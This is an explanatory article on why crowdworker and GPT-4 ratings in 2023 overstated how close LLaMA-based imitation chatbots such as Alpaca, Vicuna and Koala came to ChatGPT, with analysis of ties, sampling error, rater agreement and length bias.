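# Crowd ratings that overestimated open chat models trained to imitate ChatGPT

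## Open models, ChatGPT and the idea of imitation in early 2023

In the spring of 2023, several university groups built chatbots for less than 600 dollars each that came close to ChatGPT in early comparisons. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Each group downloaded a language model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and trained the model further on answers written by ChatGPT or a related OpenAI model. In May, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this method more systematically in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters also gave their models high marks, but the models had gained almost nothing on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. The team concluded that the raters had rewarded a copied style.

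### Base models and fine-tuning

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. It generates text by repeatedly adding a likely next word. The base model behind most of this story is LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) lists four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, or parameters (7B, 13B and so on). Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained the two smaller models on a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. About four-fifths of the text came from general crawls of the web, and the rest from code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a network of question-and-answer sites. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours.

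Base models, which are trained only on large amounts of text, often fail to follow an instruction at all, because a request followed by more requests is also plausible text. Developers address this with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, in this case requests paired with good answers.

OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series on conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model to score answers, and used reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT to produce answers that scored well. In its launch post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. It also attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers' preference for longer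 answers that looked more comprehensive. Anyone who copied ChatGPT's answers would therefore be copying a style that human preferences had already shaped.

### What OpenAI kept closed, and what it could not

OpenAI published neither ChatGPT's weights nor its training data. People could use the model only through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests and get text back. Google and Microsoft handled their newest models the same way, as Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* noted in March 2023. An outsider can ask such a system anything but cannot see its training data, its architecture, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token.

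OpenAI could not easily keep ChatGPT's answers private. By early 2023 users were posting their ChatGPT conversations in bulk on a website called ShareGPT, and others were chatting with ChatGPT bots on public servers of the messaging service Discord. A researcher could gather tens of thousands of examples without sending OpenAI any requests. OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to develop competing models with its output, which was one reason the makers of Alpaca, the first of these imitation chatbots, limited it to academic research.

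### Imitation and distillation

Training one model on another's output was not a new idea. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, had described a way to pass what a large "teacher" network has learned to a small "student". Their starting point was that a network which sorts images gives some probability to every category, including the wrong ones. A photograph of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of passing for a carrot, and those ratios carry a good deal of information about how the network generalises. In distillation the student learns to match the whole set of probabilities, the "soft targets", and not just the top answer. Many of the probabilities are so close to zero that they would hardly affect training, so the method flattens them first:

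$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for category $i$, $q_i$ is the resulting probability, and $T$ is a "temperature". Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary probabilities, and raising $T$ brings them closer together. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, then uses $T = 1$ after training.

On a test of handwritten digits, the big network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the big one's soft targets, it made 74 errors, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap. Hinton and his co-authors then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one setting, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because the big network's probabilities for the other digits contained indirect information about what a 3 looks like.

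Imitation, as the term was used in 2023, gives the copyist much less information than distillation normally does. Someone who distils a model normally knows the teacher's architecture, training data and settings, and can see the probabilities behind its answers. An imitator sees only one finished answer per request, out of the many the teacher might have given. Gudibande and colleagues point to another difference that turned out to matter. In earlier research on copying text classifiers and translation systems, the copyists trained their models from scratch, and the owner's main secret was its training data. ChatGPT also relied on a secret base model stronger than any that outsiders could obtain. To match ChatGPT, imitators would have to make up for both the missing training data and a weaker base model with a few tens of thousands of answers.

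Imitation can be targeted or broad. In targeted imitation, developers collect the teacher model's answers to one kind of task, such as judging the sentiment of tweets or answering factual questions about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. In broad imitation, they collect answers to requests of every kind, hoping to reproduce the teacher's general ability. Broad imitation is harder because the examples must be extremely varied and the finished model must still behave like its teacher on requests not included in them. The chatbots of spring 2023 attempted broad imitation.

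Judging such an attempt is difficult because most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. A common method is the blind pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees a request and two answers, without the names of the models that produced them, and picks the better answer or calls a tie. The share of requests on which a model wins or ties is its equal-or-better rate. The raters are often crowdworkers, people who earn a small sum per task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and usually have no expertise in the subject. A cheaper variant replaces the rater with a model judge. The developers paste both answers into a prompt and ask a strong language model, in 2023 usually OpenAI's GPT-4, to score them.

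A targeted test measures one ability against answers already known to be correct. The Berkeley team used MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and HumanEval (small programming tasks whose code must pass a set of checks). Such tests can reveal errors in fluent answers that a hurried rater would miss, but they cover only a small part of what people ask chatbots to do.

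### Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala

Meta licensed LLaMA for noncommercial research and decided on applications for access case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, as Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta did not deny the leak and sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but from then on anyone with suitable hardware could run and alter the model.

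Ten days later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca. They wanted a model that academics could study, since none that academics could access came close to the closed systems. They began with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers, gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, and had it generate 52,000 new instructions with answers. Alpaca thus imitated text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3.5 family, rather than ChatGPT itself, and its answers were shorter than ChatGPT's as a result.

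Students and faculty at Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a training set of about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, which were real and often multi-turn exchanges with ChatGPT. The team adapted Alpaca's training code to handle such conversations and raised the model's maximum context length from 512 tokens to 2,048. In its announcement, the team claimed that Vicuna reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

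Berkeley researchers released Koala on 3 April. In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) used about 30,000 ShareGPT conversations and HC3, a public collection of questions with both ChatGPT and human answers. They called this part of the training set "distillation data", although it contained only text and no probabilities. They also used Alpaca's examples and several public datasets, some with human ratings of model answers. They trained a second version, Koala-Distill, on only the ShareGPT and HC3 data. In a blind comparison, crowdworkers rated Koala at least as good as ChatGPT on about half of the requests.

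| Model | Released | Base model | Source of the imitated answers | Fine-tuning run | Cost as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March 2023 | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 generated by text-davinci-003 | 3 hours on 8 A100 chips | under $600 (under $500 for data, under $100 for training) |
| Vicuna-13B | 30 March 2023 | LLaMA 13B | about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations | 1 day on 8 A100 chips | about $300 (training only) |
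| Koala-13B | 3 April 2023 | LLaMA 13B | about 30,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, Alpaca's data | 6 hours on 8 A100 chips | under $100 (training only) |

The prices are not quite comparable. Alpaca's price includes the fee for generating its data, while the Vicuna and Koala teams used conversations that other people had already posted. Both teams quoted the rate for discounted cloud machines, which the provider can reclaim at any time. LMSYS estimated that Vicuna-13B would cost around 1,000 dollars without the discount.

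The 600-dollar figure also leaves out the far larger cost of training the base model. LMSYS's comparison lists 82,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) for Meta's training of LLaMA 7B. Alpaca's three hours on eight chips come to 24 GPU-hours, less than a three-thousandth of that. The developers were open about this, and nobody claimed to have built a ChatGPT from nothing for 600 dollars. Their figure covered only the last step, which relied on a base model that Meta had paid for and answers from a teacher model that OpenAI had paid for. It was not yet clear whether that step could transfer the teacher's ability to the new model.

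### "We have no moat"

Inside Google, at least one engineer thought the matter was more or less settled. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published a leaked internal document on 4 May through their consulting firm, SemiAnalysis. They said they had verified its authenticity and that it expressed one employee's opinion, which they did not share. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, named the author as Luke Sernau and wrote that the memo had circulated at Google in early April, though the leaked text has an entry for 15 April and so must have been added to later. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's usage, is a lasting advantage that protects a profitable business from competitors.

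Sernau argued that open developers were doing things with 100 dollars and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with 10 million dollars and 540 billion parameters. He gave much of the credit to low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. One programmer had used it to repeat the Alpaca training within hours on a single consumer graphics card. Because such add-ons can be stacked, Sernau expected many cheap improvements to overtake the occasional expensive retraining of a giant model. He also argued that customers would not pay for a restricted product once a free one was comparable in quality.

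That last condition is the weak point. Sernau relied on the ratings of Vicuna and Koala to support it. He called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect", but in his heading for Koala he claimed that real people could not tell it from ChatGPT. The result he cited was that users preferred Koala or had no preference a little more than half the time, which does not show that they could not tell the two apart. Other parts of the memo, such as the advice to publish small models or the point that Meta gained from free work on its architecture, would hold even if imitation failed. Readers still took the memo seriously. In *Leaked Google document*, posted the same day, the software developer Willison (2023) called it the most interesting writing on language models that he had seen in a while.

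If Sernau was right about quality, and a few hundred dollars' worth of copied answers could make an open model as good as a closed one, then a company's lead would last only until somebody had collected enough of its output. Spending money on better models would not protect any company's business for long. Geng and co-authors were concerned with access rather than profits.

In the Koala post, Geng and colleagues asked whether a handful of organisations would end up controlling capable models, leaving researchers and users to pay to query systems they could neither inspect nor change. Cheap imitation seemed to offer an alternative, though a copy was unlikely to surpass the original model.

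### The Berkeley paper

The Koala team took hope from its own ratings, which suggested that careful selection of training data might do more for open models than greater size. But in the same post, the team also suspected that small models pick up the confident style of large ones before they reach the same level of factuality. A paper testing that suspicion appeared on 25 May, and seven of the eight people who signed it had worked on Koala.

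Gudibande and colleagues built one training set for each kind of imitation. They combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3 and 10,000 exchanges with Discord bots for the broad set. They sorted 50 of the ShareGPT requests by hand and found that 31 percent were for a piece of writing, 16 percent were general questions and another 16 percent concerned code. They built the targeted set from ten question-and-answer pairs in Natural Questions, showing ChatGPT five at a time and asking for similar ones until they had 6,000 new examples.

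They then fine-tuned three base models: LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and the older and much weaker GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and, separately, the size of the base model, which they used as a stand-in for its quality. Even 150 million tokens is less than a six-thousandth of the data used in LLaMA 7B's original training. If imitation passes on ability, scores on the targeted tests should rise as the imitation data grows. If ability comes mainly from the base model, more imitation data should help little and a larger base model should help a lot.

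## Blind comparisons by human raters

Gudibande and colleagues evaluated their imitation models with human raters first and targeted tests afterwards. The makers of Alpaca and Koala had already collected their own ratings that spring. In all three sets of ratings, an inexpensive imitation model scored close to an OpenAI model, but the number of raters and prompts varied widely.

### Alpaca against text-davinci-003

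The first comparison was small. Taori and colleagues took their prompts from the evaluation set of Self-Instruct, an earlier project whose method of generating training data they had adapted. The set covers everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts. The five student authors compared the outputs blind themselves, and Alpaca 7B won 90 times to text-davinci-003's 89.

The team was surprised that such a small model did so well, and acknowledged that its evaluation might be too limited in scale and diversity. It did not publish the number of prompts or ties. Geng and colleagues, who reused the prompts for Koala, counted 180. If that is the whole set, the students recorded at most one tie alongside the 90 wins and 89 losses.

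The score of 90 to 89 is imprecise. With 179 verdicts, chance in the choice of prompts gives the win rate a standard error of almost 4 points, so a true rate anywhere from about 43 to 58 percent would fit the result. The raters had also built one of the two models. Hiding the names guards against open favouritism, but people who have worked with a model for weeks may recognise its style.

In May the same five students, with several colleagues, ran a larger test in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023). It used 805 instructions from five public sets, including 252 from Self-Instruct and 156 from Koala's own test set. The researchers gave 34 Mechanical Turk workers a 25-question qualification test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own judgements more than 70 percent of the time. These workers could not rate a comparison as a tie.

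Alpaca 7B now won 40.7 percent of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, with a standard error of 1.7 points, which puts it more than five standard errors below an even split. Because the prompts had changed as well as the raters, the second result does not strictly correct the first, but it is the better measurement and shows a clear, moderate loss. ChatGPT won 52.9 percent against the same opponent, under an instruction to keep its answers below 1,000 characters that probably lowered its win rate. LLaMA 7B, Alpaca's base model, won only 6.5 percent. Fine-tuning had clearly turned a model that people could hardly use into one that they often preferred, even though the earlier parity with text-davinci-003 was not repeated.

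### Koala against ChatGPT

To evaluate Koala, Geng and colleagues hired about 100 workers on Mechanical Turk and used two sets of 180 prompts. One set came from the Alpaca evaluation, and the team compiled the other, more conversational set from real requests that users had posted online. They removed prompts from the second set if the wording overlapped too much with a training example. They also removed prompts that were about code or in languages other than English, because the crowdworkers could not reliably review the answers.

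A copy of the second set is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. One user wanted the first act of a Shakespearean play about a porcupine who hopes to become a seamstress. Another wanted five technology companies ranked by how "pro-consumer" they are, and a third was planning a few days in Okinawa. The set also includes a multiple-choice question about banks' use of credit reports, which has one right answer. The workers were to judge both quality and correctness, but correctness doesn't apply to a request like the one for a play.

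Koala won or tied against ChatGPT in over half of the cases, which the team found encouraging. But if the share was only a little over half, ChatGPT won outright in a little under half. Unless the workers hardly ever called a tie, ChatGPT must then have won more comparisons than it lost.

Koala did better against Alpaca. On the conversational prompts, workers preferred Koala in nearly half the cases and rated it at least equal in 70 percent. On Alpaca's own prompts, the two models performed about equally. Geng and co-authors noted that each model did relatively well on the prompts that resembled its training data. They also found that Koala-Distill, the version trained only on ShareGPT and HC3 data, scored slightly higher than the full Koala, although the difference might not be significant. They therefore suggested that a larger model's answers might be all the fine-tuning data an open assistant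 needs, as long as the prompts resemble what users will ask.

### The ratings in the Berkeley paper

The May study used the same platform and much the same procedure. Gudibande and colleagues recruited 71 workers to rate answers to 255 prompts that the models had not seen in training. Workers compared ChatGPT's answer with the imitation model's, shown in random order, without knowing which was which, and they could call a tie. The team collected three ratings for each prompt, took the majority verdict and averaged the verdicts over all prompts.

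To qualify, workers had to live in an English-speaking country and have at least 100 completed tasks on the platform, with an approval rate of 95 percent or higher. The team paid them about $15 an hour and spent roughly $5,000 on all its ratings, including fees. It removed coding and non-English prompts for the same reason as before. Together, these made up 30 percent of the ShareGPT requests the team had sorted by hand.

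The workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, well above Koala's figure. Koala's raters had to consider correctness, while the new raters were asked to judge "overall subjective quality". This change in the question may explain some of the rise, but the training data and the number of prompts had changed too, and the team did not test the two wordings against each other.

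| Study | Comparison | Raters | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues, March 2023 | Alpaca 7B with text-davinci-003 | 5 student authors | not stated | 90 wins, 89 losses |
| Geng and colleagues, April 2023 | Koala-13B with ChatGPT | about 100 crowdworkers | two sets of 180 | at least tied in over half |
| Dubois and colleagues, May 2023 | Alpaca 7B with text-davinci-003 | 16 screened crowdworkers | 805 | 40.7 percent wins, no ties allowed |
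| Gudibande and colleagues, May 2023 | best imitation model with ChatGPT | 71 crowdworkers | 255 | about 70 percent wins or ties |

The two Berkeley results are not independent, and the May ratings are best seen as a second run of April's Koala experiment with new models. The team was nearly the same and used the same platform and filters, and probably many of the same prompts. The conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2024) names an online repository called "koala-test-set" as the source of its test prompts, and Hugging Face's *Koala-test-set* page credits the same repository. Neither version of the paper explains how 180 prompts became 255.

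But *WizardLM* (2023) also reported flattering results for an open model. Ten well-educated annotators ranked unlabelled answers from ChatGPT, Alpaca, Vicuna-7B and a new open model, also called WizardLM. On the most difficult instructions, they preferred WizardLM's answer to ChatGPT's more often than the reverse. So neither the Berkeley team's procedure nor the use of Mechanical Turk workers can fully explain why small open models rated so well.

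### Ties and the 70 percent figure

An equal-or-better rate adds wins and ties together. Suppose that an open model wins 30 percent of its comparisons with ChatGPT, ties 40 percent and loses 30 percent. Both models then have an equal-or-better rate of 70 percent, so they are at parity. If the open model instead wins 10 percent, ties 60 percent and loses 30 percent, its rate is still 70 percent, but ChatGPT wins three times as often as it loses.

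| Open model wins | Ties | ChatGPT wins | Open model equal or better | ChatGPT equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% | 90% |

If $E$ is the equal-or-better rate and $T$ is the share of ties, the open model wins $E - T$ of the comparisons and loses $1 - E$. It therefore wins more than it loses only when

$$T < 2E - 1.$$

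If raters judged the imitation model's output as good as or better than ChatGPT's in 70 percent of comparisons, the imitation model won more often than it lost if fewer than 40 percent of comparisons were ties, and lost more often than it won if more than 40 percent were.

Gudibande and colleagues published only the combined percentage of answers rated equal to or better than ChatGPT's, with no separate figure for ties. In May 2023 they said they were releasing the anonymised ratings, from which anyone could count the ties. In the conference version, they promised the test prompts but no longer mentioned the ratings.

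The share of ties varies widely between studies. In *HREF* (2024), university-educated raters spent about three minutes on each judgement, and only 4.9 percent of judgements were ties. In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), trained annotators scored Nvidia's model and a version of GPT-4 on a six-point scale. Nvidia's model won 28.2 percent of the comparisons, tied 46.6 percent and lost 25.2 percent, so each model was rated equal to or better than the other more than 70 percent of the time.

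Applying these shares to the Berkeley result gives a rough range. With 4.9 percent ties, the imitation model would have beaten ChatGPT by 65 percent to 30, and with 46.6 percent, it would have lost by 23 to 30. The result was therefore probably between a narrow loss and a large win for the imitation model, and only an unusually high share of ties would make it a heavy loss. Ties make the 70 percent figure imprecise, but they are unlikely to account for the high ratings.

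Counting wins and ties together can make a clearly weaker model look respectable. *AlpaGasus* (2023) compared Alpaca with AlpaGasus, a version of Alpaca trained on fewer, selected examples. Three people judged the 13-billion-parameter versions of the two models on 160 prompts, and the majority verdicts were 63 wins for AlpaGasus, 64 ties and 33 wins for Alpaca. Alpaca lost almost twice as often as it won, yet it was rated equal or better on 61 percent of the prompts.

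Fifty percent is also the wrong baseline for an equal-or-better rate. A worker who picks one of the three options at random will rate the open model equal or better two times in three. Majority voting can raise this further, depending on how a split is counted when one worker prefers the first answer, another prefers the second and the third calls a tie. *Active Instruction Tuning* (2023), which also used three Mechanical Turk workers per comparison, counted such a split as a tie. Under that rule, three workers choosing at random would produce an equal-or-better rate of 20 in 27, or 74 percent. Gudibande and co-authors do not give their rule.

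The Berkeley workers did not all choose at random, since they rated some models well above others. But if even some of them did, every model's rate would move towards two-thirds or three-quarters, which would raise the rate of a weaker model. A rate of 70 percent is therefore impressive only if the raters were paying attention.

A tie does not necessarily mean that two models are equally able. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, and found that 30 to 40 percent of the votes were draws. They had GPT-4.1 grade the difficulty of 3,000 requests. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests, but the gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. On an easy request, both answers may be good enough. If many of the 255 Berkeley prompts were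 easy, a weaker model could have tied with ChatGPT on them even if it was much worse on harder ones.

### Sampling error and disagreement among raters

With only 255 prompts, some of the result is luck. A different selection of 255 similar prompts would have given a slightly different rate, and the standard error measures how large that difference would typically be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{255}} \approx 0.029$$

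One standard error is about 3 percentage points, so two standard errors either side of 70 percent give a range of roughly 64 to 76. For Koala, with 180 prompts in each set and a rate near one half, one standard error is closer to 4 points, so a result of over half on one of those sets could easily have been under half with different prompts.

Raters who judge the same two answers tend to be right or wrong together, so three ratings for each of the 255 prompts do not amount to 765 independent observations. Taking the majority helps when one worker makes a mistake, but not when all three miss an error, and adding workers would not fix that either.

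Gudibande and colleagues do not report how often the workers agreed with each other. Studies from the same months suggest that agreement in similar work was modest at best. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues found that a screened worker agreed with the majority of three others 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), agreement among three workers ranged from 0.27 for the comparison with Vicuna to 0.61 for another pair of models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

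Agreement between annotators was higher in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), where pairs scored 0.72 on about 120 comparisons, with half a point when only one of them called a tie. The researchers still concluded that this much noise made some earlier evaluations with few examples unreliable. The Berkeley study was larger than many of its time, and its standard error of 3 points is small enough to support the claim that raters saw the two models as close, but too large to determine whether they saw them as equal.

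### More data and larger models

The Berkeley team also had workers rate imitation models it had trained on different amounts of data and from base models of different sizes. The ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off as the amount of data grew, but they kept rising as the models grew from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Ratings by GPT-4 followed much the same pattern.

Both trends should be read with some caution. When two rates each have a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4, or somewhat less if the same prompts are hard for both models. A real gain of 5 points from additional data could therefore have gone unnoticed. The smallest model was GPT-2 and the other two were LLaMA models from four years later, so part of the rise with size reflects a better family of base models. This matters little for the team's argument, which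 was about the quality of the base model, but it means that the evidence for the effect of size alone comes from only two models, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B.

Ratings also rose with model size, which shows that the raters could tell a weak imitation model from a stronger one. They may have correctly identified the best imitation model but still overestimated how close it came to ChatGPT.

The levelling off of the ratings cast some doubt on the hope that Geng and colleagues had placed in well-chosen data in April. Seven weeks later, largely the same people called imitation a shortcut and recommended building better base models. The ratings alone would not have justified this change of mind, because the April advice was to choose better examples and the May experiment added more examples of the same kind. But Gudibande and colleagues took the plateau as a hint that something was wrong with the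 approach, and went on to test the models on questions with known answers.

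## Ratings by GPT-4 in place of people

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Several of Alpaca's developers built an evaluation tool, AlpacaEval, in May 2023. In the comparison that comes with it, a thousand judgements by Mechanical Turk workers cost $300 and took about ten hours, while a thousand by GPT-4 cost less than $14 and took 24 minutes.

A model judge needs no special training, only a prompt that explains how to compare the answers. It can give a pair of scores, a ranking or just the name of the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also describes judges that score one answer at a time and judges whose prompt includes a correct solution. When the Vicuna and Berkeley teams compared their models with ChatGPT, they gave GPT-4 two answers and no solution, so it had to detect any errors on its own.

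### Vicuna's 90 percent

LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 questions and mark the answers. There were ten questions in each of eight categories, such as role-play, coding and maths, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities). For each question, LMSYS gave GPT-4 the answers from Vicuna-13B and another chatbot, and GPT-4 scored both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's scores added up to 638, or 92 percent of ChatGPT's total of 693. LMSYS reported this as "90%*" in the title of its announcement, and in the note for the asterisk it called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

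GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45 percent of the questions. ChatGPT won the other 55 percent, so it won more often than it lost, regardless of ties. With only 80 questions, the standard error is 5 to 6 points, so another set of questions might have produced an even result, but 45 percent is still much less impressive than 92 percent.

The two figures are compatible because a model that narrowly loses a question still earns almost as many points as the winner. A model that lost all 80 questions by 8 points to 9 would still reach 89 percent of the winner's total.

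A ratio of scores also needs a meaningful zero, and GPT-4's scale does not have one. LLaMA-13B, Vicuna's base model, scored 513 points, or 74 percent of ChatGPT's total, without fine-tuning. With LLaMA's score as the starting point, Vicuna covered 125 of the 180 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT, or 69 percent. Even that figure is unreliable, because GPT-4's score for an answer depended on which other answer it was paired with.

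| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

Vicuna's total varied by 66 points depending on the opponent, which is more than the 55 points that separated it from ChatGPT.

The order of the answers probably affected GPT-4's ratings too. According to AlpacaEval's developers, the Vicuna team did not randomise it. Zheng and colleagues, who included most of the Vicuna team, later gave GPT-4 pairs of similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65 percent of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for another 30 percent. The test was hard because the answers were so similar that even people could not always tell them apart. LMSYS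 did not state whose answers came first, so the order could have helped or hurt Vicuna.

In June 2023 the same group introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 can score each answer separately. Vicuna-13B averaged 6.39 out of ten, compared with 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 2.61 for LLaMA-13B. Vicuna's score was 80 percent of GPT-3.5's, and LLaMA's was 33 percent, down from 74 percent in the earlier test. LLaMA had not changed, so the percentages depend heavily on the questions and the marking scheme. They can be used to rank models, but not to measure how much of GPT-3.5's ability a model has.

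### GPT-4 and the crowdworkers

Gudibande and colleagues adapted the Vicuna procedure in May 2023. They also put two answers in one prompt, but they asked GPT-4 to rank them, which removed the problem of summed scores. The answers were to the same prompts as in their crowdworker evaluation. Like the workers' ratings, GPT-4's ratings stayed roughly flat as the amount of imitation data grew and rose with the size of the base model. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT slightly more strongly than the workers did.

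The team concluded from this that GPT-4 might be a cheap substitute for human raters on some tasks, but might also share some of their biases. If it does, its agreement with the crowd is weak evidence that the imitation models were good, because the same polished wording could have misled both. A shared bias is plausible because developers often train chat models on human preferences. Zheng and co-authors gave this training as a reason to expect model judges to agree with people.

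On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts, mostly graduate students, in 85 percent of comparisons without ties, while the experts agreed with each other in 81 percent. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. GPT-4 could therefore predict a person's preference about as well as another person could. But it could agree with people this often while making the same mistakes they do.

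The group also tested whether GPT-4 could detect mistakes. GPT-4 graded pairs of answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and marked a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In at least one case it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. Telling GPT-4 to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6, and generating that solution separately and adding it to the prompt cut them to 3. The sample is tiny and limited to maths, but it shows that GPT-4 accepted errors from the kind of model that the Vicuna and Berkeley teams had used it to judge.

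GPT-4's scores could also fail to reflect a gain in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Vicuna-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on their full dataset, which had more than 70 times as many tokens. GPT-4 gave the two versions almost identical average scores, 5.95 and 6.00, while the base model averaged 2.74. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the version trained on the smaller set scored 37.3 and the other scored 47.1. The team concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 prefers. The rise on MMLU conflicts with the Berkeley team's finding that more imitation data did not help on such tests, but in both experiments GPT-4's ratings barely changed as the data grew.

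GPT-4 might also have favoured the imitation models because they were trained to imitate ChatGPT, another OpenAI model. Zheng and co-authors found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 percent higher than human raters did, but considered the data too limited to establish a bias. AlpacaEval's developers suspected that judges prefer models trained on similar data, but later found that training a model on the judge's own answers did not seem to raise the model's win rate much.

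### Alpaca's near tie and AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, originally text-davinci-003. In an early results table, Alpaca-7B had a win rate of 26.5 percent, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Two months earlier, Alpaca's developers had recorded a near tie between the two models.

Much of the difference may come from the prompts. The authors had used only the Self-Instruct evaluation set, which supplies less than a third of AlpacaEval's instructions. When AlpacaEval's developers compared equal-sized samples from each of its sources, Self-Instruct was the worst at separating models. LMSYS had similarly complained in March that leading chatbots handled these prompts so well that people struggled to see a difference. A near tie on such prompts is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally able.

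But the prompts cannot explain everything, because crowdworkers had given Alpaca a 40.7 percent win rate on almost the same 805 instructions in AlpacaFarm. That experiment capped answers at 300 tokens, whereas for AlpacaEval the developers generated new text-davinci-003 answers without the cap. Both the judge and the length of the answers Alpaca was compared with had therefore changed, so the whole drop from 40.7 to 26.5 percent should not be attributed to GPT-4 being better at spotting errors.

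The same table gives Vicuna-13B 70.4 percent and ChatGPT 86.1 percent. If odds of winning combine as they do in chess ratings, Vicuna would beat ChatGPT in roughly 28 percent of direct comparisons, well short of parity. AlpacaEval's developers thought that even these results overrated open models, because the test's simple instructions left out the more advanced uses at which closed models were better.

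### Correcting for length

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers. On pairs of answers whose lengths differed by more than 30 characters, AlpacaEval's developers found that the Vicuna team's judge chose the longer one 74 percent of the time, AlpacaEval's own judge 68 percent and crowdworkers 64 percent. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority of the workers 62.2 percent of the time, almost as often as another worker did (65.7 percent). The developers also had the impression that both the workers and the model judges put style above factual accuracy.

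Zheng and colleagues tested whether model judges prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds no information. They took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91 percent of cases, but GPT-4 did so in only 9 percent. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis which argued that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, some of the apparent bias toward length is a reasonable preference for fuller answers.

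Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the opponent, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in general quality between the two models. The middle term is the effect of length, where $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the typical size of such differences, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the effect. The $\tanh$ function makes the effect level off as the difference in length grows. The last term accounts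 for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction. After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculated the probability for every instruction and averaged the results.

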